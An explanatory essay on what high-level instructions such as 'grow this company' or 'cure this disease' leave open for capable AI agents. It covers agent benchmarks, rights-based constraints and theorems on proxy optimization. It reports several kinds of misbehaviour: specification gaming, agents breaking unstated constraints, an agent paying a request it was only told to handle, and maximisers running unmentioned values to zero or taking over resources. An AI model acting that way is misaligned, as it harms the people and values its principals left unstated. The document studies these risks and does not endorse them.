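# What high-level instructions leave open when given to powerful AI systems

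## What does a high-level instruction say, and what does it leave out?

A high-level instruction, such as "cure this disease" or "grow this company", specifies a result and leaves the method to whoever does the work. Patients give such instructions to doctors, owners to managers, and ministers to civil servants. People now also give them to AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them send messages, move money, edit files and work for long stretches without supervision. These instructions don't come close to describing a complete course of action, so something else has to settle the rest.

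Suppose the founder of a firm with forty employees tells a capable AI system to "grow this company" and gives it access to the firm's books, customer list and bank account. She has said that the company should get bigger, but not which measure of size should increase, by when, by what means, how much risk the firm should take, or who may be made worse off.

Business researchers have struggled for decades just to choose a measure of growth. *Small Firm Growth* (Davidsson, Achtenhagen and Naldi, 2010), a review of that research, lists sales, employment, assets, physical output, market share and profits as the usual candidates. It reports a study that picked out the fastest-growing tenth of a large sample of firms on each of six indicators. More than 40 percent of the firms qualified on at least one indicator, and 2.5 percent qualified on all six. So a system could make the founder's company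 grow very fast by one measure while it didn't grow at all by another.

The instruction also leaves the means open. A firm can sell more of what it already makes, move into a related product, take over work it used to contract out, or enter an unfamiliar business. It can do any of these by expanding its own operations or by acquiring other firms. Combining the six measures with these four routes and two methods gives forty-eight possibilities, before considering the deadline. The deadline matters because a firm in a hurry can use price cuts and heavy marketing to grow at the expense of profit. In Australian and Swedish data that Davidsson and colleagues describe, firms that began with high profit and low growth were two to three times as likely to end up with both high profit and high growth as firms that began with high growth and low profit.

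Even "this company" can be ambiguous. The same review describes a software entrepreneur who split his firm of some 150 people into separate companies, and raises the question of which of them to measure afterwards. The instruction also leaves open who might be harmed by growth. Three surveys of small-firm owners found that fear of harming employees' well-being deterred them from growth more than any other concern. The founder may well share that fear, but the system could not learn this from her three-word instruction.

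### The terms

The founder is the *principal*, the person or body that gives the instruction and on whose behalf the system acts. A larger company is the *end*, the result she asks for. A *plan* is a full course of action, including its side effects, so doubling sales with layoffs is a different plan from doubling sales without them. A *prohibition* is a rule against certain actions, such as killing or fraud, whatever the end.

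Let Π be the set of all plans the system can carry out, E the plans in Π that achieve the end, and F the plans in Π that break some prohibition. The *permitted plans* are those in E \ F, which achieve the end and break no prohibition. An *open point* is a feature of the plan that neither the instruction nor the prohibitions settle. For example, layoffs are an open point if some permitted plans include them and others do not. *Discretion* is the freedom to choose among the permitted plans, and the system has it whether or not the founder meant to give it.

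Many of the points an instruction leaves open are trivial, such as the typeface of the new brochure. An instruction is *underspecified* when it is compatible with several plans that differ in ways someone cares about, even if that someone is not the principal. For example, the founder might be indifferent between two plans that her employees, or people in the town where the factory stands, would rank very differently.

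### Four ways to fall short

Philosophers of language use the word "ambiguous" more narrowly than most people, who tend to apply it to any unclear instruction. The narrower sense is useful here because instructions can be unclear in different ways, and each needs a different fix.

An expression is ambiguous, in the strict sense, if it has two or more meanings. "Sell the stock" can mean the shares or the goods in the warehouse. The principal has one of these in mind, so asking which one would settle it.

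According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents, uses "Book a reasonable flight" as an example of a missing requirement, and the phrase also illustrates vagueness. Some fares are clearly reasonable and others clearly outrageous, but the word "reasonable" doesn't settle the cases in between. The agent already understands the word, but somebody still has to decide where to draw the line.

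An instruction has an omission when every word is clear but a requirement is missing. In a hypothetical example from an article by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, someone asks a household robot for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house. The robot cooks the cat, which nobody had listed as off limits. Listing more requirements helps only partly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), programmers who try to write down every preference a robotic car should respect always end up with an incomplete list.

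The last kind of gap is in the goal itself, which the principal may not have made definite yet. The founder might like the idea of a big company and also like answering to nobody, without ever having asked herself what she would do if growth required outside investors. She would then have no settled view to report yet. The work can still go ahead. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a research department can set itself a fairly ill-defined goal and still find reliable ways to pursue it.

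"Grow", then, is general but hardly ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives a similar example, in which a speaker with three sisters in three cities says that she will visit one of them. Her meaning is clear, but the listener doesn't know which city she will go to. How much this generality matters depends on the setting. In the same entry, a customer who orders filet mignon and gets it raw will complain in a restaurant but not at a butcher's shop.

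Scholars draw these lines differently. The linguist Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and Vagueness*, treats the two as distinct kinds of uncertainty, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* classes vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity. For an agent, the classification matters less than whether the kinds of gap lead to different behaviour, and some evidence suggests they do.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses (the software around a model that gives it tools, context and ways to ask the user), for 20,160 runs in all. When goals were unclear or missing, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask. When constraints were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance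 with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. The agents finished the job but broke rules they had not received or could not make out, so a principal who checked only whether the work was done would miss the violations.

It is less certain whether a vague phrase is worse than leaving the detail out. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make wrong assumptions with confidence, whereas deleting it could make them notice the gap. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned goals, context or constraints. Both findings can be true, since an agent that notices a gap may still be unable to fill it.

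### Saying too little and asking for the wrong thing

King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) uses the story to describe machines that optimise a badly chosen objective: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." This is *misspecification*, in which an instruction or objective specifies something other than what the principal wants.

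The founder, by contrast, may want a larger company, in which case her request is correct but incomplete. As a rough test, an instruction is underspecified if the principal can fix it by adding to it ("grow, but keep the staff and don't borrow"), and misspecified if she has to take part of it back.

The test does not classify every case. Midas could have kept his wish and added "except food, drink and my family", which makes it look as if he said too little. Writers on AI often do not separate the two faults for this reason. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI company DeepMind, define *specification gaming* as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) traces it to "misspecification or underspecification" of the task and does not say which.

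The outcome depends on how the system treats what the instruction leaves out. If it takes "grow" as a partial description of what the founder wants, it can settle the open points by consulting her other wishes, asking her, or following custom. If it takes the word as the complete objective and picks annual sales as the number to maximise, it has adopted a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what she wants, and gives no weight to anything she left out. The same instruction is then wrong rather than just incomplete. The god who granted Midas's wish interpreted it in this second way.

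### Is there one intended course of action?

Recent research on agents mostly defines underspecification more tightly than this. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a query underspecified when the query and the available context do not uniquely determine the intended sequence of actions. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it. The agent could just as well have declined the request, told the user about it or asked what to do.

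They turn the definition into a check that runs before each action. Suppose the agent proposes a tool t with settings a, to carry out a subtask s. The action passes only if the context supports no different action for the same subtask:

¬∃(t′, a′): (t′, a′) ≢ (t, a) and (t′, a′) is admissible for s

"Admissible" means roughly that the tool suits the subtask and that its settings trace back to the user's request or the results of earlier steps.

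All this assumes that an intended course of action exists, which a paper by She and colleagues calls "THE user-wanted sequence of concrete actions" (capitals in the original). The assumption is harmless for "request $30 from Daniel". But the founder has no such sequence in mind, which is a large part of why she delegated the job.

If one applies the check to her instruction anyway, the result depends on how finely the agent has divided the work. With "grow this company" as the subtask, nearly every action has an admissible rival, so the check would block nearly all of them. But the check takes its subtask from the agent's own plan. Once that plan has narrowed the job to "send these fifty customers the discount offer", there may be only one supported action left, and it passes, even though the contestable decision was to offer discounts in the first place. This is not a serious flaw in a tool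 for short tasks (the action records in its tests average about two steps), but it means the definition can't be extended to instructions like the founder's.

The benchmarks rest on the same assumption. Huang and colleagues use one intended specification as the reference for every version of a task. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies research agents, removes details from a "complete query" and scores the answers against the original. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies how clear an instruction is while keeping the correct safe action the same. The assumption is practical, because responses can't be scored without a right answer to compare them with.

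Pu and colleagues cut details from requests, then discard any result that is a complete request for something else. For example, cutting "between the age of 18-34" from a request to find users leaves "find me all users", which they count as a new task. This filter removed 18 of 233 candidates in one of their three sources. They could tell that a detail was missing because they had the longer request to compare against. An instruction like "grow this company" usually has no longer version, so this method can't show what it leaves out.

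### Why capability widens the problem

A human manager who receives the founder's instruction has perhaps fifty working hours a week, one set of contacts, and a bank and a staff who can each refuse to cooperate. He can't haggle separately with ten thousand customers or bid for every public contract in the country on the same afternoon. He can't carry out most of the plans that would achieve the founder's goal, and many of the others never occur to him. Founders have always been able to leave out rules against such plans, much as the parties to a contract leave things unsaid, partly because the manager's limits made those rules unnecessary.

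In the notation above, Π reflects those limits. If the same instruction is given to a system that can do everything the manager can and more, Π grows. As long as the prohibitions stay the same, every plan that was permitted before is still permitted, along with new ones. The new plans are likely to include the strangest and largest, since the manager could already carry out the modest ones.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives a more dramatic example. A weak system with the goal "cure this person's cancer" will probably look for compounds that attack cancer cells, as its makers intended, but the same goal becomes problematic in a very powerful system. The paper illustrates the danger with the goal "make paperclips", which is compatible with taking over the Earth's resources to make them. This thought experiment assumes a system that pursues its goal literally, and today's language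 models are often better than that at understanding what people mean. But even a system with excellent judgment has more permitted plans to choose from than the manager had.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places the ability to interpret underspecified objectives at the top of its scale of goal complexity, so the agents with the most options might also be the best at telling which one the founder would like. That could make up for the wider choice where she has a preference for the system to find. It helps less with her employees, whose preferences may differ from hers, and on points where she hasn't yet formed a view. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) observes that people weigh their many goals against one another automatically, often without noticing, and argues that setting the right scope for a goal matters more as systems get better at optimising a single one.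 The manager did some of that weighing for the founder, and his limits made much of the rest unnecessary.

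## How much do the instruction and the prohibitions fix together?

An instruction and a set of prohibitions both narrow the choice by exclusion. From Π, everything the system can carry out, the instruction keeps only E, the plans that achieve the end, and the prohibitions then take away any that belong to F. If nothing survives, the system can't do the job without breaking a rule. If exactly one plan survives, the instruction and the prohibitions have fixed everything between them. Otherwise someone, or something, still has to choose. (Economists model delegation in much the same way, with a principal who limits the available actions and an agent who picks from the rest.)

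The instruction and the prohibitions each rule out plans that the other allows. Leaving the founder's money in the bank and ignoring her customers breaks no prohibition, but it won't grow her company. Billing people for goods they never ordered is fraud, even though it might grow the company for a while.

### A toy count

Suppose a health foundation tells an AI system to cure a disease, and the plans that would cure it differ on six points: which patients come first, which countries, which method, how soon, how much risk, and who pays. Suppose also that each point has four options. Then there are 4⁶ = 4,096 plans, and picking one takes log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits of information, or twelve well-chosen yes-or-no answers.

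Now add ten prohibitions. Each removes a fifth of the plans, independently of the others, so it also removes a fifth of whatever the others have left:

4,096 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 440 plans, or about 8.8 bits

Ten prohibitions have settled 3.2 of the 12 bits. At 0.32 bits each, narrowing the options to a single plan would take about 38 prohibitions in total.

The instruction may well fix more than the prohibitions do. If the system could carry out about a million plans (2²⁰) and only 4,096 (2¹²) of them would cure the disease, the instruction supplies 8 bits. But each time greater capability doubles the number of plans that achieve the end, it takes about three more prohibitions of this strength to keep the number of remaining plans the same.

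### Why the count misleads

Nobody can say exactly how many options an open point has. If the system also has to choose among sixteen typefaces for the foundation's leaflets, the 4,096 plans become 65,536 and choosing one takes 16 bits, though the typeface makes no difference to any patient. Grouping options together would lower the count.

Prohibitions also overlap. Many plans that involve forgery also involve fraud, so a ban on forgery adds little to a ban on fraud. If all ten prohibitions in the example removed the same fifth of the plans, 3,277 would survive. If they never overlapped, five would be enough to remove every plan. So ten equally strict rules can leave most of the plans or none of them, depending on how much the rules overlap, and the count in the example is based on an assumption about that overlap.

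What people care about is how far the outcomes differ. Suppose person i rates each plan π with a number uᵢ(π). Then a better measure of what remains open, for that person, is the distance between the best and the worst permitted plan:

Sᵢ = max uᵢ(π) − min uᵢ(π), over all π in E \ F

Every patient's spread is close to zero across four hundred plans that differ only in their leaflets, but a patient's spread can be very large across just two plans that save different people. So a prohibition can remove many plans and change little, because it reduces someone's spread only if it removes that person's best or worst remaining plans. Bans on killing and fraud remove some of the worst plans for the people they protect, but they don't reduce the difference between a mediocre plan and an excellent one.

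### Five ways to cure sickle-cell disease

In the most common severe form of sickle-cell disease, a child inherits the sickle gene from both parents, and the child's red blood cells stiffen, bend out of shape and block small blood vessels. The blockages cause episodes of severe pain, called vaso-occlusive crises, as well as organ damage and often an early death. Suppose the foundation has a billion dollars and tells its system to cure this disease.

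One plan is to buy gene therapy. For the treatment Casgevy, doctors collect a patient's blood-forming stem cells, and a laboratory uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make them produce a form of haemoglobin normally found before birth. Chemotherapy then clears the patient's bone marrow to make room for the edited cells. CRISPR Therapeutics (2026), which developed Casgevy with Vertex, reports that 64 people received the edited cells in 2025 and that the treatment brought in $116 million that year. That is about $1.8 million a person, including both sickle-cell patients and patients with beta thalassaemia, a related disorder. At that rate, the foundation's billion dollars would pay for about 550 people, not counting hospital costs.

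Few people have received Casgevy so far. CRISPR Therapeutics (2025) counted 39 recipients by the end of September 2025, and 30 more followed in the last three months of the year. The company says the countries that had approved Casgevy by May 2026 had more than 60,000 eligible patients aged 12 and over. In July the US regulator extended its approval to children from the age of two, which the company expects to make about 5,500 more patients eligible. It reported that more than 750 people had begun the process by November, so roughly one eligible patient in ninety had started. All 39 countries that have approved Casgevy are in North America, Europe or the Middle East, but most people with sickle-cell disease live in sub-Saharan Africa and India.

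Another plan is to pay for stem cell transplants from healthy donors. Doctors have cured patients this way for decades, but it works best with a sibling whose tissue type matches, and most patients don't have one. The patient's body can reject the transplant, or the donor's immune cells can attack the patient.

The foundation could instead deliver cheaper treatment where most patients live. It would test newborns, give affected children antibiotics and vaccines, and supply hydroxyurea, a daily medicine that makes crises less frequent. Hydroxyurea is an ongoing treatment, so somebody has to keep supplying it.

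Screening, by contrast, takes place before a child is born. A blood test shows whether a person carries the sickle gene. If both partners carry it, they can use IVF and choose an embryo without the disease, test during pregnancy, adopt, or accept the risk.

The foundation could also put the money into research. CRISPR Therapeutics is working on a way to edit stem cells inside the body, which might make treatment simpler and much easier to deliver in poor countries. In February 2026 that work had not yet reached trials in patients.

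| Plan | Who is helped | When | Does it count as a cure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | About 550 people with access to a specialist hospital | Within a year or so of starting treatment | Probably, for the patient; the patient's children can still inherit the gene |
| Donor transplants | Patients with a suitable donor and a specialist hospital | Within months, if the transplant takes | Yes, for the patient; the patient's children can still inherit the gene |
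| Medicine and newborn care | Many times more patients, mostly in Africa and India | Within months, for as long as supplies last | No, it controls the disease |
| Carrier and embryo screening | Couples at risk, and perhaps their future children | Over a generation | It cures no patient, but fewer people are born with the disease |
| Research on editing inside the body | An unknown number of future patients | In some years, if it works | Possibly |

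A strict reading of "cure this disease" might exclude medicine and screening, since neither cures a patient. That would rule out the plan that helps the most people now, which the foundation may not have intended. If the phrase means that the disease should disappear, screening does more to achieve that than gene therapy, because a patient with edited blood cells can still pass on the sickle gene.

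Even for a single patient, the word "cure" has no firm threshold. The trade magazine RT relays a company figure for sickle-cell patients aged 12 and over who received Casgevy, all of whom stayed free of crises for an average of 35.3 months. Vertex (2025) describes its results in children aged 5 to 11 as consistent with those in older patients. These results are impressive, but three years of follow-up can't show that the effect lasts a lifetime. Vertex (2026) writes that the treatment has been "shown to reduce or eliminate" crises, while the news site BioPharma Dive uses the stronger phrase "essentially cure". A buyer may have to choose between these descriptions. In December 2024, BioWorld reported that the US government had agreed outcomes-based deals for two sickle-cell gene therapies, and such deals need a definition of success.

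So the first filter in the model is less precise than it looks, because two people who agree on every fact about the five plans could still disagree about which of them belong to E.

None of the five plans breaks a widely shared prohibition, assuming that patients consent and couples screen voluntarily, but their effects on patients differ greatly. For a two-year-old in rural Nigeria, the medicine plan could decide whether she reaches adulthood, and the gene-therapy plan would change nothing. A patient in Boston who already takes hydroxyurea and still has crises would probably prefer the gene-therapy plan. The foundation can also split its billion dollars among the five in any proportion, so there are too many permitted plans to count.

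### The case for few, firm constraints

There is a strong case for keeping the prohibitions thin, starting with the fact that they have to bind everyone's systems. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that every civilian AI system should respect a set of *negative* rights, which protect people from interference. Their examples include the rights to life, property, personal security and freedom from torture. *Positive* rights, by contrast, entitle people to receive something, such as education.

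Most countries already protect these negative rights to some extent, often through criminal law. They don't need to agree on the reasons. One country may base the right to life on religion and another on its constitution, and a system that respects the right satisfies both. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect countries to agree more easily on making AI respect these rights than they have on making governments do so, since even an authoritarian state doesn't want machines violating rights on its streets of their own accord.

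In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) draws on political philosophy to explain why human rights might serve as a shared standard. People hold reasonable moral beliefs that conflict, and nobody can prove one theory to everyone else. Building a single moral theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel considers human rights promising because thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have each found their own grounds for them.

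A short list of constraints also leaves room for different goals, so a hospital and a mining company can run otherwise unrelated systems under the same list. Engineers can test those constraints once and reuse them.

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, adds an argument from the risk of error. If a system concludes that the best thing to do is to kill millions of people, either its makers really want this or the system has gone wrong. Error is so much more likely that a flat ban on such killing should improve the system's behaviour, even if nobody knows what went wrong. To use made-up numbers, suppose the prior chance that anyone sensible wants the killing is one in a million, and the chance that the system is misaligned on this point is one in a hundred. If these are the only two explanations, the odds that the system is right are about 1 to 10,000.

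Barrington also claims that absolute constraints would stop a system from replacing humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently, even if the system correctly calculated that this would increase total happiness. On Barrington's account, they would also keep a system that learns by trial and error from trying catastrophic actions even once, and would let engineers give a system a duty not to interfere with its off switch without having to make it indifferent to being switched off. These arguments are theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments.

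The argument from error also suggests limiting absolute bans to the few things that people are nearly certain in advance they don't want. If the system proposes spending the foundation's money on screening, there may be a 30 percent chance that the foundation would want this. With the same one-in-a-hundred chance of misalignment, the odds are about 30 to 1 that the proposal reflects what the foundation wants rather than misalignment.

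### How a constraint handles risk

Even a short list of prohibitions needs some numbers, such as how much risk of death is acceptable. In November 2024 BioWorld reported a death in Beam's early trial of another sickle-cell gene therapy and linked it to the risks of busulfan, a chemotherapy drug that clears the marrow. A system that refused to do anything that might kill a person could not offer gene therapy or most transplants, or even send out a delivery van.

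Bajgar and Horenovsky deal with this by having the system estimate how likely a plan is to violate a right, and how badly. Human courts or similar bodies make the final decision on what counts as a violation, and the system learns to predict their judgments. It blocks any plan whose risk is above a threshold and applies a smaller penalty to plans below it. Suppose R is the most reward the system can earn from its task, and q is the highest chance of a violation that anyone will tolerate. A penalty of R/q for a violation makes every plan with a greater chance than q a net loss on average, even if the plan earns the full reward. If q is one in a thousand, the penalty is a thousand times R.

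(Bajgar and Horenovsky write the penalty as R/p and define p as the probability with which the system should respect the right. This looks like a slip. With p at 0.999 the penalty would barely exceed the reward, and a plan with an even chance of violating the right could still pay.)

Penalties below the threshold do rank some of the permitted plans. Hydroxyurea puts patients at less risk than chemotherapy does, so the foundation's system would tend to choose it. But the ranking reflects only harm the system might cause. The system would receive no penalty for leaving a child in Nigeria untreated, so it could get the best possible score on rights by spending the whole budget on leaflets.

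Barrington's model ranks duties strictly ahead of everything else. The system calculates how badly it expects each act to violate its duties, rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number n, and uses expected value to break ties. Suppose one killing has a weight of −1, and chemotherapy kills one patient in a thousand (an invented rate). Treating one patient then has an expected weight of −0.001. If n is 0.1, this rounds to zero, so the system may treat the patient.

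If a programme for 500 patients counts as a single act, its expected weight is −0.5, which doesn't round to zero, so the system would reject the programme even though it would accept each patient separately. Barrington discusses a related case, in which a system splits one forbidden act into many small risks, and suggests finer rounding as the risks add up. A hospital system with that rule might treat patients for a while and then refuse the next one. Most people don't consider a death from treatment the patient agreed to a killing, and a system that shared this view would avoid the problem. Its decisions would then depend on a definition of killing that somebody has to write.

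Barrington says that context determines n and gives no general method for choosing it. The acceptable level of risk also remains open, with or without the ban.

Breaking ties is most of what a system does, although the phrase makes it sound minor. All five sickle-cell plans could have a rounded weight of zero, in which case they are tied and the value function alone chooses among them. Barrington's constraints would still prevent a massacre, as he intends, but they have no bearing on how the foundation should divide its money.

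Bajgar and Horenovsky accept this about their own proposal, writing that their constraints need a positive goal beside them. They give the example of a cleaning robot, which could keep a house clean by getting rid of the people who live there. The constraints rule that out, but the robot still needs the goal of cleaning. The two also warn that AI could respect human rights and still leave the world much worse than it might have been, even apart from the danger that a strong optimiser will push against the constraints.

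They do answer the objection that the values everyone shares are too few to be useful. They point out that nearly every country protects life, bodily integrity and property to some degree, and has courts to make that protection precise. A shared list would therefore prevent many serious harms, but these facts don't show that anyone could use it to choose between hydroxyurea and gene therapy.

### Would more prohibitions close the gap?

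In principle, the foundation could remove all of the system's discretion by banning every plan but one. But some of those bans would themselves be decisions about whom to help first. "Never spend more than $10,000 on one patient while another goes without medicine" would exclude most gene therapy. "Never pay for screening until every living patient has treatment" would delay screening for a long time. The foundation would have to make these decisions before it could write the rules.

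Some additions are easier. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention the protection of competition and financial stability, which their list leaves out, and a right not to be lied to by AI systems, which Russell has proposed. These would exclude some bad ways to run a screening campaign or grow a company, but would still allow all five sickle-cell plans.

Governments are also less likely to agree on a longer list. Suppose each prohibition is acceptable to 95 percent of governments, and objections to different prohibitions are independent. Then about 60 percent of governments would accept a list of ten, and about 14 percent would accept the 38 needed to reach a single plan in the toy count. In practice, a government that accepts one rule is likely to accept others like it, so acceptance would fall more slowly. But the rules added late would probably be more contentious than a ban on torture, which would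 make acceptance fall faster.

Bajgar and Horenovsky quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who observes that charters use abstract language to promote agreement, which leaves people to disagree later about what the rights cover. Similarly, a rule vague enough for everyone to sign may not exclude the plan its supporters wanted to prohibit.

In the embryo-screening plan, the same right to life could give couples very different options, depending on how an AI system handles disagreement between countries. Under Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, a cautious system could avoid anything that might count as a violation anywhere in the international system. If one country's courts held that the right to life protects embryos, such a system would stop offering embryo selection everywhere, including in countries that permit it. But Bajgar and Horenovsky also want to leave national bodies some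 latitude where values differ, which would let each country decide whether to allow embryo selection.

### Would positive rights?

Positive rights look more promising because they are about what people should get. A right to health care would give the foundation's system a reason to prefer plans that reach patients who have no treatment at all, which no list of negative rights would do. Gabriel makes the same comparison in general terms. He writes that negative rights have wide support but don't show which goals to put first, while positive rights offer more direction but have much less support in practice. He also notes that international law already recognises entitlements to goods such as food, shelter and health care, so a lack of official texts doesn't explain the weaker support.

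It is also unclear who would owe these things. Bajgar and Horenovsky consider the state the natural provider of health care and pensions, and see no reason why every AI system should have to supply them. Most people would see nothing wrong with a private foundation spending its money on sickle-cell research, even if patients somewhere lacked basic medicine. The foundation can still have a negative duty, because, as Bajgar and Horenovsky point out, a right to health care also implies that nobody should obstruct another person's access to care. Its AI system should therefore not hire every blood specialist in a poor country and leave other patients there without a doctor.

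A foundation that fully accepted the right to health care would still have to weigh a lasting cure for a few hundred people against years of medicine for many more, and patients alive today against those whom research might help later. Bajgar and Horenovsky describe one way to handle such conflicts, taken from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Courts treat most rights as principles to realise as far as possible, and when two rights conflict, a court weighs them according to the circumstances of the case. An AI system could try to learn this weighing from past judgments. The choice of plan would then depend on the weights, and people who accept the same right can disagree about them.

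Something similar has already happened with principles written for AI. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 such documents by Jobin and colleagues, who found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The reviewers also found substantial disagreement about what the principles mean and who must follow them. Gabriel gives the example of fairness, which some people apply only to procedures, such as whether a system is biased, and others apply to results, including who gains and who loses from the technology. The foundation's system could count as procedurally fair if it bought gene therapy for 550 people and chose them by an unbiased lottery among patients at specialist hospitals. Someone who cares about results would ask why the lottery left out patients in Nigeria.

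## What happens to things the instruction does not mention?

The founder's instruction to "grow" doesn't mention her employees' evenings, the river behind the factory or the firm's reputation for honest dealing. A system that carries it out could leave these things alone, improve them by accident or use them up. Most formal work on the problem studies a system that maximises a proxy objective, because its behaviour is simple enough to prove theorems about. Under fairly general assumptions, such a system uses up the things its instruction doesn't mention.

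*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the state of the world as a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, s₂, …, s_L). Each number measures an *attribute*, something the principal always wants more of, so the principal's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. Both U and C are continuous.

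The principal gives the system an objective that mentions only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The objective is continuous too, and rises with each attribute it mentions. The system then changes the world step by step, staying within the resource limit, until the objective is as high as it can go. Theorem 1 concerns where this ends. If the state settles at some point s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every unmentioned attribute k

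To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute were still above its lower bound when the system finished. The system could reduce that attribute slightly without affecting the objective, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective does mention. This would raise the objective, so the system could not have finished. The argument does not assume that the system is hostile to the things left out.

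The proof doesn't use the principal's own utility either. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the theorem only needs the objective to rise with the attributes it mentions. It therefore also covers things that other people value and the principal doesn't, such as a clean river, as long as they compete with those attributes for resources. This condition matters because if contented employees sell more, a system that maximises sales has a reason to keep them contented. The model excludes this case by assuming that more of any attribute always uses more resources.

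Theorem 1 leaves open whether the principal ends up worse off, because the gains might outweigh the losses. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which they don't. For every number u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

has to be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. When the condition holds, then for any u, any incomplete objective and any attribute k that it omits, there is a level B such that if bₖ is below B, maximising the objective eventually brings the principal's utility down to u or less. The theorem runs the other way as well: if the condition fails, some incomplete objective exists that doesn't guarantee this loss. So if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the principal can lose any amount.

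### Four attributes and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which stands for the users' limited attention. Let zero be the lower bound for each. (With squares, pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the swap argument only works down to zero.)

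The best feasible state has 5 on each attribute, since 4 × 5² = 100, and scores 20. A system that maximises ad revenue alone reaches 10 on revenue and 0 on everything else, for a total of 10.

Mentioning two attributes helps, but the total can still end up lower than it started. Suppose the website starts with 1 each on revenue and engagement quality and 7 each on diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The designer tells the system to maximise revenue plus quality, and the system raises those two together while lowering the other two together. The total rises to 20 when all four attributes stand at 5. The system continues because its objective is still rising, and it stops with about 7.1 on each of the attributes it was given and 0 on the others. The total is now 14.1. The objective has risen steadily from 2 to 14.1, so a designer who watched only the objective would have seen constant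 improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots show the same rise and fall whichever two attributes the designer picks. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues saw similar curves in a more realistic setting, when they trained systems against a simplified model of the reward.

### What prohibitions add

Now suppose the system maximises only ad revenue, but prohibitions keep each of the other three attributes at 3 or above. Those minimums use 3 × 3² = 27 of the budget, which leaves 73 for revenue. Revenue reaches √73 ≈ 8.5, and the total is about 17.5. If the prohibitions protect only two of the three attributes, revenue rises to √82 ≈ 9.1, but the total falls to about 15.1.

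| Guaranteed by prohibitions | Ad revenue | The other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| 3 on two attributes | 9.1 | 3, 3, 0 | 15.1 |
| 3 on all three | 8.5 | 3, 3, 3 | 17.5 |
| 4 on all three | 7.2 | 4, 4, 4 | 19.2 |
| Best feasible state | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

Prohibitions that guarantee fairly modest minimum levels of some attributes save three quarters of what the maximiser would otherwise have destroyed. But the attribute that nobody thought to protect still falls to zero, and each protected attribute ends up at exactly its guaranteed minimum.

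This last point follows from Theorem 1 if one treats a prohibition as a higher lower bound, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't discuss prohibitions. A maximiser will go exactly as far as each prohibition allows. At the founder's company it would pay the legal minimum wage, give the shortest lawful notice and discharge the maximum permitted amount of waste, unless doing better increased growth. The people who wrote those rules may have expected most firms to do much better than the rules required.

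### Changing the objective along the way

The designer in the example could have stopped the system when the total reached 20, or given it something else to maximise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when these interventions work. They assume an *efficient* system, which gives up an unmentioned attribute only to free resources, and spends everything it frees on the objective. Without this assumption, a system might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain on a mentioned one, and in the worst case the only safe move is to switch it off at once.

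They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of resources:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Theorem 3 concerns an objective that mentions the J attributes with the highest sensitivity and values them as the principal does. Any efficient change that raises this objective also raises the principal's utility, as long as it stays close enough to the current state. In the website example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer was right to mention the first pair. When all four attributes are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, and the guarantee no longer holds. The designer has to notice this in time, so the system must not change the world faster than people can react.

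A stronger result holds if the system can also keep the unmentioned attributes fixed. In each round, the designer mentions the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and lets the system trade one for the other. From the same starting point, the first round could move revenue and diversity from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, for a total of 18. The second round does the same for quality and well-being, raising the total to 20. Under the paper's assumptions, this procedure always converges on the best feasible state.

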